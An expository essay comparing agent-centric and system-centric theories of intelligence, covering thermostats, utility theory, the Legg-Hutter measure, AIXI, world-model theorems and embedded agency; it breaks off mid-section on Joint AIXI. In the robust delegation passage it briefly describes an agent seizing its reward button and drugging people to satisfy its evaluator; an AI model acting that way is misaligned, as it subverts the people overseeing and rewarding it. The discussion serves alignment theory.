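# Agent-centric and system-centric views of intelligence: should an agent and its environment be modelled as one dynamical system?

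## The two views and the vocabulary they need

Agent-centric and system-centric views of intelligence differ over what a theory of intelligent behaviour should describe. On the agent-centric view, intelligence belongs to an agent, a decision maker whose goals, beliefs and choices can be described separately from its environment. Decision theory and reinforcement learning both work this way. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. On the system-centric view, intelligent behaviour belongs to the agent and the environment together, and is explained by their joint dynamics, meaning how each changes the other from moment to moment. This view grew out of cybernetics, the study of feedback and control in animals and machines, and researchers in artificial life and embodied cognition have continued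 it.

### A thermostat described twice

A thermostat set to 20 °C switches the heater on when the room cools to 19 °C, switches it off when the room warms to 21 °C, and leaves it as it was between those temperatures. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979), one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, ascribed to such a device three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot, or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. In McCarthy's description, when the thermostat believes the room is too cold, it sends the furnace a message saying so. McCarthy conceded that nobody needs this language to understand a thermostat, but defended it as legitimate, partly to provoke people who thought it sloppy. Such language becomes more useful with machines whose inner workings people understand less well.

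The other description has no beliefs or goals in it. It has two quantities, the room's temperature $T$ and the heater's setting $h$, which is 1 for on and 0 for off. The room loses heat to the outdoors and gains it from the heater:

$$\frac{dT}{dt} = -k\,(T - T_{\text{out}}) + q\,h$$

Here $k$ stands for how fast the room leaks heat and $q$ for how fast the heater supplies it. Suppose it is 5 degrees outside and $q/k$ is 30. The room would approach 35 degrees if the heater stayed on and 5 degrees if it stayed off. With the thermostat connected, a room that starts at 10 degrees warms to 21, the heater turns off, the room cools to 19, and the heater turns on again. This cycle repeats as long as the weather stays the same. It keeps the room near 20 degrees, although the model specifies only the two switching points. The room alone has no tendency to stay near 20 degrees, and a disconnected thermostat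 has no room to regulate.

The two descriptions agree while everything works and differ only when there is a fault. If the temperature outside falls to −15, the heater runs without stopping and the room settles at 15 degrees. That figure follows from the equation, whereas the thermostat's beliefs and goal show only that it still believes the room is too cold. If the wires to the furnace are cut instead, McCarthy would still credit the thermostat with knowing whether the room is too cold, because that helps whoever has come to repair it. The joint description no longer has a loop to analyse, only a cooling room and a switch that has no effect on it. Each description is therefore more useful for some faults, and the thermostat alone gives no reason to discard either.

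### States, policies and coupling

The state space of a system is the set of all conditions it can be in. For the thermostat and room, it contains every pair of a temperature and a heater setting. Temperature alone is not enough, because a room at 20 degrees may be warming or cooling, depending on the heater. A good state includes everything about the past that helps predict what comes next. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook, explains the same requirement in reinforcement learning, where it is called the Markov property.

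The cognitive scientist Randall Beer, in *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent*, defines a dynamical system as an ordered set of times, a state space, and a rule that turns the state at one time into the state at a later time. A trajectory is the path a system takes through its state space. An attractor is a state or set of states towards which nearby trajectories converge, such as the thermostat and room's cycle between 19 and 21 degrees. Not every system has an attractor. W. Ross Ashby, the cyberneticist behind much of the system-centric view, wrote as if every isolated system reached some equilibrium. *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, a web page on his work, proposes "attractor" as the modern word for Ashby's "equilibrium" and adds that some chaotic systems wander over nearly all their states without settling.

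An open system takes inputs from outside, while a closed system takes none, so its present state alone determines what happens next, or at least the probability of each outcome. The room is open because it receives heat from the heater, and the thermostat is open because it senses the room's temperature. Two systems are coupled when each affects how the other changes, and a coupled system is the two taken together as one closed system. The thermostat and room form a coupled system if the weather stays constant, but if it varies, the modeller has to include the weather too. In control engineering, systems form a closed loop when they influence one another in a cycle, and an open loop when something breaks that cycle, according to FBSwiki's *Introduction*, part of an online companion to a control-engineering textbook. A heated house in changeable weather therefore has a closed loop but is still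 an open system, because the weather affects it from outside.

The agent-centric view adds two terms that the joint description of the thermostat managed without. A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its action from what it has observed or from its internal state. A reward is a number that the agent receives at each step, and a maximising agent tries to make the sum of its rewards as large as possible. Usually the sum is discounted, so that later rewards count for less:

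$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1$$

In the textbook's formalism, the environment is a function $p(s', r \mid s, a)$, which gives the probability that the next state will be $s'$ and the next reward $r$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$.

### What the dispute is about

Both sides agree that dynamical systems theory applies. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the same textbook, uses the theory to set up the problem of reinforcement learning. Beer's definition of a dynamical system covers Turing machines and finite state machines as well as differential equations. In *On the Proper Treatment of Dynamics in Cognitive Science*, Beer warns that the idea of a dynamical system is too weak on its own to be a scientific theory of anything. Someone who says only that an agent and its environment form one dynamical system has therefore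 claimed almost nothing.

The agent-centric view makes the environment passive only in a narrow sense. In a Markov decision process (the formalism just described), the environment responds to every action with a new state and a reward, and what the agent does now can ruin its options later. But the modeller fixes the function $p$ before the agent's first step, and it does not change afterwards. Nothing in $p$ has goals as such, so a chess opponent who badly wants to win is modelled as a set of probabilities over replies. The environment also does not modify the agent, except that rewards change a learning agent's policy through the agent's own learning rule. No action leads to a state in which the agent runs a different learning rule, or in which a falling rock has destroyed its processor.

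The system-centric view drops this asymmetry. McShaffrey and Beer (2026) write equations of the same general kind for the agents and the environment in *Viability Space Decomposition*. Each part is open to inputs from the others, but the whole system is closed, with no inputs from outside. When an agent dies, its variables drop out of the model and the environment continues without it.

The two views disagree partly over what "behaviour" means. According to *Introduction*, a policy alone is sufficient to determine behaviour. According to Beer, behaviour is a trajectory of the complete coupled system, and nobody can properly attribute it to one component. Both statements are true under their own definitions, because a policy determines what the agent would do in every situation but not which situations come up.

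The remaining disagreement is about explanation. Suppose researchers know both the agent's rule for choosing and the environment's rule for responding, and want to explain why things went well. Those who take the agent-centric view would cite the choosing rule and how much reward it earns, while those who take the system-centric view would cite the joint trajectories of agent and environment and whether they stay within the limits of survival.

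### Modelling, success and location

This disagreement combines three questions: what to model, what counts as success, and where intelligence is located. People often treat an answer to one as an answer to another.

The modelling question is about the unit of analysis. Beer, in *Information and Dynamics in Brain-Body-Environment Systems*, holds that the proper unit is the whole system of brain, body and environment. One can accept this and still have no view about what the system is supposed to achieve. *The dynamics of perception and action* (2006), for instance, models agent and environment as a coupled pair and reads the attractors as stable solutions to a task, but someone has to supply that task.

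The two views define success differently, roughly as a sum to maximise or a limit to stay within. An agent that maximises reward does better the more it collects. *A dynamical systems perspective on agent-environment interaction* (Beer, 1995) instead describes the fit between agent and environment as a constraint that their coupled trajectories either satisfy or don't. When the constraint is survival, it applies to the agent's essential variables, such as energy or temperature, which must stay within limits for the agent to live.

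An example from *Finite Markov Decision Processes* shows how much this can matter. A robot collects empty cans and runs on a battery whose charge is either high or low. It earns 1 for each can and loses 3 whenever the battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue and recharge it. Suppose a successful search brings in two cans on average, and a search takes a high battery down to low half the time and runs a low battery flat one time in ten. A robot that recharges whenever the battery is low then averages 1.33 per step. A robot that always searches averages 1.58, although it runs flat about once every twelve steps. The robot that always searches therefore earns more reward, but it would soon die if charge were an essential variable and nobody came to the rescue. The modeller could raise the penalty until recharging earned more, but would then be deciding how bad it is to run flat.

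The remaining question is where intelligence is located. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined machine intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (Djordjevic, 2026) takes this definition as one of several starting points. Assessing one agent across environments makes sense only if the ability stays with the agent when the environment changes. Proponents of the system-centric view reply that behaviour arises from the interaction between agent and environment. This is true, but it takes a further argument to show that intelligence also belongs to the two jointly. For example, salt dissolves only when there is water around, but chemists still call the salt soluble.

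Actual research mixes the answers freely. Beer studies a simulated creature that evolved to catch falling circles and avoid falling diamonds, and analyses the creature and its environment as one coupled system, a fully system-centric approach. Yet the evolutionary algorithm that produced the creature maximised a score based on its horizontal distance from each object when the object came level with it, and nothing in the task threatened the creature's survival. *Cognition spaces* (2026) has the opposite combination. Its agent has a policy, as in reinforcement learning, but the policy affects viability, the system's distance from energy depletion, collapse or irreversible damage. The degree of agency is how much the expected total viability over some period depends on the system's own policy. Djordjevic leaves the standard of success open, measuring capability as the probability, averaged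 over environments, that a system stays viable or reaches its goal. The user of the measure has to specify which of the two applies, because physics alone does not determine this.

There are also two intermediate views. One keeps the maximiser but treats it as an embedded agent inside its world. Such an agent is made of the same stuff as its surroundings, is smaller than they are, and can be changed by them. The other view holds that the observer chooses where to draw the agent's boundary. Similarly, jbkjr (2021) denies in *Grokking the Intentional Stance* that there is any observer-independent fact about whether a system is an agent.

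### Where the views come from

Ashby described an organism as alive while its state stays inside a region bounded by physiological limits, and McShaffrey and Beer trace their own approach to that idea. In the 1990s, Beer combined it with modern dynamical systems theory as a framework for designing and analysing autonomous agents. The agent-centric line owes more to decision theory, which lies behind much of reinforcement learning. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave decision theory its axioms for rational choice in the 1940s. A recent branch of the agent-centric line is agent foundations, a research programme within AI safety on what an agent is and how an ideal one would reason. One post on that kind of question, *measuring intelligence and reverse engineering goals*, begins with AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent that maximises reward across a whole distribution of environments, and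 objects that such a standard overlooks agents that are good at pursuing something other than reward. The two lines have never been entirely separate. Working in cybernetics, Conant and Ashby proved around 1970, under stated assumptions, that any regulator that is both as successful and as simple as possible must match the structure of the system it regulates. They concluded that a brain, so far as it succeeds in keeping its owner alive, has to form models of its environment. Such models look a good deal like the beliefs in agent-centric accounts.

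### The forager

A forager lives on a line with food at one end. Its energy $e$ runs from 1 to 4 and its distance from the food $d$ runs from 0 to 6, which makes 28 living states. At each step it picks a move $a$ of −1 (towards the food), 0 (stay) or +1 (away), except that no move can take the distance below 0 or above 6. Every step costs one unit of energy, including a step spent standing still. Reaching food refills the energy to 4:

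$$d' = d + a, \qquad e' = \begin{cases} 4 & \text{if } d' = 0 \\ e - 1 & \text{if } d' > 0 \end{cases}$$

If $e'$ is 0, the forager dies permanently. Food refills the energy before the check for death, so a forager that uses its last unit of energy to reach the food survives. For example, a forager with energy 2 at distance 2 can move towards the food twice, which takes it first to energy 1 at distance 1 and then to energy 4 at distance 0. If it stands still on the first step instead, it has energy 1 at distance 2 and dies on the next step whichever way it moves.

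The rules contain no reward or policy. They also do not specify whether the forager's energy belongs to the agent or the environment. Most people would count it as part of the forager, but *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats even an animal's muscles and skeleton as part of the environment, because the agent cannot change them at will.

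## The case for modelling an agent as a maximiser

The forager's rules do not specify what it prefers, so it is not yet an agent in the agent-centric sense. Suppose it would rather eat than go hungry, and rather go hungry than die. This ranking determines what it chooses when the outcome of each option is certain, but not whether it would stay hungry or take a path that probably leads to food and might lead to death.

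### From preferences to utilities

Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed how to get from preferences to numbers. They considered preferences over gambles, where a gamble is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, and made four assumptions:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two gambles, even if it is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
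- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, never changes which of them the agent prefers.

From these they proved that the agent acts as if it maximises expected utility, the average utility of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities:

$$EU(L) = \sum_i p_i\, u(x_i)$$

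Here $L$ is a gamble that gives outcome $x_i$ with probability $p_i$, and $u(x_i)$ is the utility of that outcome. The proof also shows how to find the utilities. We can give eating a utility of 1 and dying a utility of 0. By continuity, the forager finds certain hunger exactly as good as some gamble between eating and dying. If the chance of eating in that gamble is 0.9, hunger has a utility of 0.9. An even chance of eating or going hungry then has an expected utility of 0.95, and a 96% chance of eating with a 4% chance of dying has an expected utility of 0.96. So the forager will choose the second gamble despite the risk of death, even if it has never faced either gamble before.

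The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, and the theorem doesn't imply that the agent consciously wants to maximise $u$. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains that one can treat utilities as basic and work out what an agent should prefer, or treat preferences as basic and derive the utilities. Von Neumann and Morgenstern started from preferences. People often violate the independence axiom in experiments, so the axioms work better as a standard for an ideal agent than as a description of human beings.

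The function $u$ is useful to the agent-centric view because it depends only on outcomes. Anyone who knows the forager's utilities can apply them to gambles from any source, including an environment nobody has built yet.

### Reward over time

An agent usually faces a long series of choices, and the early ones affect which later ones it gets. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) describes this as a loop in which the environment sends an observation and a reward, the agent replies with an action, and the cycle repeats. The agent is a function $\pi$ that gives the probability of each action, and the environment is a function $\mu$ that gives the probability of each observation and reward, both given everything that has happened so far. This is more general than a Markov decision process, because both functions can depend on the whole past.

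Reward supplies the agent's goal. Legg and Hutter considered building a goal into the agent, but that would limit each agent to one goal. Explaining the goal in language would assume too much of the agent, since even a dog couldn't follow the explanation. With a reward signal, the agent always tries to get more reward, and the environment determines what earns it. Oddly, this makes the goal part of the environment, $\mu$, rather than the agent, which matters to later criticism of reward as an account of goals.

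One example is a game in which a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins a dollar if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head, which wins half the time. If each coin lands heads more than two thirds of the time, guessing two is better. An agent that doesn't know the bias has to learn it from the results, and may lose some money in the process.

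How much reward an agent should give up to learn depends on how long it has. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per step, while another explores for 80 steps, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1 per step. After 100 steps the explorer has 36 and the other agent has 90, and the explorer catches up only at step 640. Discounting settles such comparisons by setting a horizon. With $\gamma = 0.95$, an agent plans about 20 steps ahead, and a reward of 0.7 that is 100 steps away is worth just over 0.004 now. Legg and Hutter did not want a definition of intelligence to depend on the choice of horizon, because for every horizon there is some task that needs a longer one. They dropped the discount and admitted only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1.

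### A measure of intelligence and an ideal agent

Legg and Hutter arrived at their informal definition, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, after surveying some 70 others, according to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). The formal version is a weighted sum:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

$\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the intelligence of agent $\pi$. $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the expected total reward of $\pi$ in environment $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of $\mu$, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a fixed reference computer. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most.

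The weights are needed because nobody can take a plain average over infinitely many environments. They also give higher scores to agents that use Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. A complex environment can still be very easy, for example if it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does.

The measure ranks some simple agents as one would hope. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess, which has a small weight. An agent that records which action tends to bring a reward after each observation scores higher, since many environments have at least that much structure. An agent that looks two steps ahead generally does better still. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then slide down for a large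 one. Over two steps, climbing and sliding gives about five times as much reward as resting, but an agent that considers only the next reward will normally rest.

AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, built it by combining decision theory, which works out the best action when the probabilities are known, with Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which supplies probabilities when they are not. AIXI begins with every computable environment as a hypothesis and updates the weights as evidence comes in:

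$$w(\mu \mid h) \;\propto\; 2^{-K(\mu)}\,\mu(h)$$

Here $h$ is the history so far, and $\mu(h)$ is the probability that $\mu$ would have produced its observations and rewards in response to the agent's actions. Suppose one hypothesis is 3 bits shorter than another, so it starts out 8 times as probable. If the shorter one gives each of the next four observations a probability of one half, and the longer one predicts all four with certainty, the evidence favours the longer one by 16 to 1, making it twice as probable as the shorter one. AIXI then considers all possible futures under all the remaining hypotheses and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. It needs no separate rule for exploring, because an action likely to yield useful information already has a high expected reward.

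*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, describes AIXI as optimal on average. No other agent gets more reward when environments are averaged using the $2^{-K}$ weights, though another agent may get more in a particular environment. Legg and Hutter tell a story in which a less intelligent player might do better. Someone points to twenty $10 notes, one at a time, and asks "Yes or no?" Each "yes" wins the note, so by the thirteenth an intelligent player has learned to say yes. The questioner shoots anyone who says yes to the thirteenth, so a player who hadn't noticed the pattern might survive. Legg and Hutter still count "yes" as the intelligent answer, even though it is the wrong one if success means staying alive, because they take intelligence to lie in doing what the evidence supports.

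The choice of reference computer is a more serious problem. Changing computers adds at most a fixed number of bits to any program, but an environment's weight falls exponentially with program length, so a hundred extra bits divide it by $2^{100}$. Legg and Hutter argued that the choice hardly matters because the fixed number is small for reasonable machines, and Hutter still wrote in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) that AIXI was "completely and essentially uniquely defined". *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) then proved that if a different reference computer sets the weights in the measure, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum, and any computable policy can score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

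Bad weights can also ruin AIXI's own behaviour. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes Jan Leike and Hutter's "dogmatic prior", under which AIXI strongly believes that it will never get any reward again if it departs from some arbitrary policy. AIXI therefore keeps to that policy and never finds out that the belief is false. Evidence eventually corrects a bad start for someone who only predicts a sequence, because they see the next item whatever they guessed, but an agent sees only the results of what it does. The measure is therefore a family of measures, and anyone who uses it has to argue for their choice of weights.

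$K$ is uncomputable, so $\Upsilon$ and AIXI are too. Hutter constructed a version of AIXI with limits on time and program length, and others have proposed approximations. AIXI also cannot model itself as part of its environment. Researchers still use $\Upsilon$ as a reference point. Genewein and colleagues use it informally to place human-level AI and superintelligence on one continuum, with AIXI at the far end.

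### Comparing agents and predicting what they do

The formula keeps $\pi$ and $\mu$ separate, so a researcher can hold the agent fixed and change the environment. Legg and Hutter point out that if someone altered the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player and Deep Blue would be useless. This difference doesn't show up in their games under the ordinary rules.

One has to decide what counts as the agent, though. AIXI is a learning algorithm, so Genewein and colleagues argue that it should be compared with a language model's architecture together with its training procedure. To compare AIXI with a trained model, one would first have to give AIXI the same training data.

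The separation also helps with prediction. If the forager receives a reward of 1 for every step that ends at the food, with later rewards discounted, its best policy is to walk straight to the food and stay there, wherever it can still reach it in time. A full list of its moves would have 28 entries, one for each living state, whereas the reward can be stated in one sentence. If somebody then moves the food to the other end of the line while the forager is at distance 3 with energy 3, we would predict from the list that it will walk to where the food used to be and starve, but from the reward that it will turn round and reach the food with its last unit of energy.

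The prediction from the reward would be wrong if the forager were unaware of the move or had only a fixed habit of walking one way. It would then follow the list. A researcher who knew its internal rule could work out what happens from the joint dynamics without mentioning rewards. The agent-centric description is most valuable when nobody knows the internal rule. Nobody knows Kasparov's, for example, but anyone can expect him to try to win under the new rules.

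### Can a utility function fit anything?

Critics object that a utility function can be fitted to any behaviour. Any system, even a falling rock, is a perfect maximiser if we assign a utility of 1 to every history in which it does what it actually does and 0 to every other history. The axioms don't prevent this. If someone picks tea over coffee, coffee over juice and juice over tea, we can always treat "tea when the alternative is juice" and "tea when the alternative is coffee" as different outcomes, which removes the cycle.

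One can reply that such a function is useless because it is as long as the behaviour it describes, whereas a compact one can be used to predict behaviour. Legg and Hutter illustrate Occam's razor with a similar case, the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. It fits the rule $2k$, which gives 10 next, but it also fits $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$, which gives 58. Although infinitely many rules fit the sequence, people still use the short one and check whether the next number agrees. Similarly, the reward for reaching food is a substantive claim about the forager because it is much shorter than the list of moves and also covers cases not on the list.

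A good utility function must be compact, but it must also rule out most of what the system might have done. A function that gives every outcome the same value is as short as possible, yet it fits any behaviour, because an indifferent agent may do anything. By this standard, some systems are maximisers to a useful degree and others are not, which is a more modest claim than that every system has a utility function. Whether every system's behaviour can be translated into beliefs and goals is a separate question.

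### The world-model theorem

Fitted beliefs may also have nothing to do with the real environment. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) note that one can assign beliefs and a utility function even to a purely random policy, which takes no understanding of the world to produce. They asked instead whether an agent that is good at achieving many goals must have a policy that contains true information about its environment. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had suggested in 1991 that it need not, because the world is its own best model and an agent can keep sensing and reacting.

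The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, fixed transition probabilities and at least two actions. It also assumes that the agent sees the full state and can reach any state from any other. This last condition excludes the forager, which cannot return from death. It allows the can-collecting robot if somebody always rescues it when its battery runs flat.

The agent takes a goal as input and follows a deterministic policy. A goal combines steps such as "eventually reach this state" or "be in that state next", either in sequence or as alternatives. Its depth $n$ is the number of steps in its longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of at most $\delta$ if, for every goal up to depth $n$, its chance of success is at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues assume nothing else about how the agent works. They do not need von Neumann and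 Morgenstern's axioms, which they say current AI agents do not satisfy.

To see how the proof works, suppose someone wants to learn how often a search takes the robot's battery from high to low. The true probability is one half, but they can only look at the robot's policy. They give the robot a goal that lets it either search or wait as its first action, and then requires it to make ten searches from a high battery. If it searched first, it succeeds if at most $k$ of those ten drain the battery to low. If it waited first, it succeeds if more than $k$ do. Its first action therefore shows which result it treats as more likely.

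The questioner starts with a low $k$ and raises it. The chance of at most 4 drained batteries in ten searches is about 0.38, so a perfect agent waits. The chance of at most 5 is about 0.62, so it searches. The switch at 5 gives an estimate of $(5 - \tfrac12)/10 = 0.45$. With a hundred searches, the switch comes at 50 and the estimate is 0.495. A less competent agent gives a less precise estimate. One with a failure rate of one half might switch at 4, 5 or 6, which gives estimates between 0.35 and 0.55. Repeating this for every state, action and result recovers all the transition probabilities without the robot ever searching.

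In general, the estimate $\hat P$ of a transition probability $P$ satisfies

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

A test with ten searches has depth 21, and for a perfect agent and $P = \tfrac12$ the bound is 0.16. With a hundred searches, the depth is 201 and the bound falls to 0.05. Greater depth can compensate for much lower competence. An agent that maintains only a tenth of the best possible chance of success up to depth 201 has the same bound of 0.16 as the perfect agent at depth 21.

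Rare events are an exception. With a hundred trials, a perfect agent gives the same answers whether something never happens or happens 0.6% of the time, because zero occurrences is the more likely result in both cases. So the agent can meet the standard without knowing about a hazard that would matter a great deal over thousands of steps.

The theorem does not apply to short-sighted agents. Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent is optimal only for goals that it must achieve immediately after its first action, its policy puts no limits on the transition probabilities. Such an agent only has to pick the action most likely to achieve the goal, however likely that is. A robot whose goal is a low battery on the next step will search rather than wait, whether searching drains the battery half the time or nine times in ten. That probability can affect the robot's choice only when the goal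 takes more steps.

They also tested the method on agents that had learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so no useful bound on the failure rate applied, but the method still recovered the probabilities fairly well. For the agents with the most experience, the average error fell from 0.066 at depth 10 to 0.031 at depth 200. But these agents worked by learning an explicit model and planning with it. The experiment therefore shows that the method can work on agents that fail completely at some goals, but it does not test whether an agent without an explicit model would come to contain a model.

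### Randomness and partial observation

Many real agents act partly at random and cannot see the full state of their surroundings. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to both. For random policies the failure rate has to be below one half. An agent that tossed a coin between the two alternatives would always have at least half of the best possible chance of success, and its choices would reveal nothing. Below that limit, the error after $m$ trials is at most

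$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)L}{m}} + \frac{2L}{3m} + \frac{1}{m}, \qquad L = \ln\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}$$

For $P = \tfrac12$, a hundred trials and a perfect agent, this is about 0.07. It rises to about 0.12 at a failure rate of 0.4 and grows without limit as the failure rate approaches one half. Randomness makes the recovered model less accurate, but a competent agent must still have one.

Cifuentes also proved that much simpler goals are enough for deterministic agents. The original goals allow every possible order of successes and failures, so the number of alternatives grows exponentially with the number of trials, whereas the new goals have only two. For instance, we could ask the robot to choose between a single low-battery search that runs the battery flat and a run of $s$ such searches that don't. If the true chance of running flat is one in ten, a perfect agent prefers the run up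 to $s = 21$ and the flat battery from $s = 22$. We can infer from this switch that the probability is between about 0.099 and 0.103.

The result for partial observation is stranger, because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, which then never knows where it is. This is possible because the goals have no deadline. After its first action, the agent can move at random until it happens to have made the required number of attempts, so the only skill it needs is choosing the more likely alternative at the start. Cifuentes points out that such an agent can achieve a goal without realising it, and that a penalty for taking too long might make the result false. The goals also refer to the true states of the world. If they referred only to what the agent observes, an agent to which everything looked the same could be optimal without knowing any of the probabilities.

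### Where the knowledge is

Both results support the agent-centric view on one important point, that the policy contains information about the environment. The policy must contain it because the questioner learns it from the policy alone. This is more than Conant and Ashby's theorem established. Richens and colleagues object that the "model" in that theorem is only a deterministic policy, which might take the same action in every state.

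The theorem applies to agents that can take on many long goals at once and do well from the start, so it is compatible with a restricted form of Brooks's suggestion. The questioner looks at the agent's first action, before it has had a chance to try things out. An agent that has to explore first will do badly on such goals, so the theorem doesn't cover it, and for that agent the world may well serve as its own model. The theorem also doesn't cover McCarthy's thermostat, which has one fixed goal and can't be given another.

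Richens and colleagues add that they have shown only that the policy contains the model. They do not claim that the agent uses the model to plan, or make any deeper claim about what the agent knows.

An agent's policy can also depend on information stored outside the agent. Suppose the robot has no information about batteries in its memory but can read a chart on the wall that lists how often each kind of search drains them. While the chart is there, the robot passes every test, and the questioner recovers the right probabilities from its policy. Someone who took the robot to another building and opened it up would not find those probabilities inside. The theorem still holds, because a policy is a rule for what the robot does given what it sees, and in the original building it always sees the chart. The theorem therefore shows that the knowledge is in the rule connecting what the agent observes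 to what it does, but not how much of the machinery behind that rule is inside the agent.

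## Placing the maximiser inside its world

Nothing in AIXI's environment can change how AIXI chooses. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) drop this assumption but keep the agent's beliefs, goals and choices. They call an agent that is outside its world dualistic, and compare it to someone playing a video game. The player sees the game only on the screen and affects it only through the controller, so the game is a function from button presses to pictures. A clever enough player could hold the whole game in mind, and would never have to think about their own brain, which isn't in the game.

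An embedded agent has none of these advantages. It may have no clear channels for input and output, especially if the world contains copies of it. It is too small to store a complete model of the world. Its ordinary parts let it examine and improve itself, but they can also go wrong.

### Four problems for an embedded agent

In decision theory, an agent is supposed to compare what would happen under each action. But an embedded agent may know its own program well enough to predict what it will do, and then it is unclear what "would happen" if it did something else. If the agent uses conditional probabilities, it has to divide by zero, because the action it won't take has a probability of zero.

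Agents that reason by logic can do even worse. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, a program can take either $5 or $10. It searches for proofs about what each choice yields, takes the $5 if it can prove that this yields more, and otherwise takes the $10. Let $P$ be the statement "taking the $5 yields $5, and taking the $10 yields nothing". If the program found a proof of $P$, it would take the $5. "The program takes the $10" would then be false, and in logic a false condition implies anything, so $P$ would be true. The program can derive this, so it can prove that if $P$ is provable, then $P$ is true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement. Given enough time, the program therefore proves $P$ and takes the $5.

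An agent could instead act at random occasionally to learn about its other options. This often helps, but the results of a random act can differ from those of a settled habit. Suppose an applicant for a security guard job is interviewed by someone who is very good at predicting people. A theft on a random impulse might go unpredicted and unpunished, but the interviewer would foresee thefts by someone disposed to steal and reject them. An applicant who learned from random thefts would therefore underestimate the consequences of being disposed to steal.

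An embedded agent has difficulty modelling the world because its model is part of that world. Similarly, a map of an unfinished road cannot be accurate if the builders will read it and build the road to prove it wrong. Two rock-paper-scissors players who can predict each other face a similar problem. Game theorists solve it by having each player choose every move with a probability of one third, but their solution treats the players as a special part of the world.

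Demski and Garrabrant use the term robust delegation for the problem of building a more capable successor, or improving oneself, without losing the original goal. Suppose AIXI's programmers press a button to reward it whenever it does something they like. AIXI could get more reward by seizing the button than by working out what they want. One remedy is for the agent to score each plan's expected outcome with its current evaluator, so that a plan to tamper with the evaluator scores badly. Someone still has to specify the evaluator, though, and if it refers to human preferences, the agent might give people a drug that makes them want only the drug.

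The remaining problem, subsystem alignment, is to stop an agent's parts from working against the whole. A house-building agent might delegate the stairs to a sub-agent that cares only about stairs, and the sub-agent might sacrifice the rest of the house for better stairs. Such a conflict can also arise by accident, when an agent searches a large space of possible solutions and finds one that has goals of its own. Evolution, for example, selected organisms for reproduction but produced some that want many other things.

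### Why AIXI cannot contain itself

AIXI considers every computable environment, but no program can compute AIXI. Weighing its hypotheses exactly requires knowing what every program will output, including programs that run forever without producing anything. An ordinary computer can approach these weights from below by running more and more programs for longer. AIXI's choices are harder to compute than its weights, because when two actions are almost equally good, the approximations may never show which is better. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes that if AIXI plans over an infinite future, no program can even produce guesses that always eventually settle on AIXI's action.

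A world with a second AIXI in it is therefore not among AIXI's hypotheses. Demski and Garrabrant point out that AIXI's predictions would still be almost as good as those of any computable predictor. But the existing proofs that AIXI also acts well assume that the true environment is among the hypotheses. Replacing both AIXIs with ordinary programs doesn't help if each tries to predict the other by running it, since neither simulation would ever finish.

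In 2015, Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano found a way around this, called a reflective oracle. It is a hypothetical device that programs can query about the probable output of any program, including programs that query the same device. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether its own output will be 1 with a probability above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Any fixed answer would be wrong, so the oracle answers yes or no at random with equal probability. The program then outputs 1 exactly half the time, and the oracle's definition allows either answer when the probability is exactly at the threshold.

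AIXI agents with such an oracle can include one another among their hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call this an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach, partly because an ordinary program can approximate such an agent more closely the longer it runs. Their main reservation is that the ideal agent still has unlimited computing power.

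### Joint AIXI

Wyeth and Hutter's own subject is a more direct repair, which researchers had usually assumed would fail without proving it. Joint AIXI treats its actions and percepts (its observations and rewards) as one long sequence of data and applies Solomonoff's theory of prediction to all of it. Unlike ordinary AIXI, it judges a hypothesis by how well it predicts the actions as well as the percepts:

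$$w(\nu \mid h, a) \;\propto\; w(\nu)\,\nu(h, a)$$

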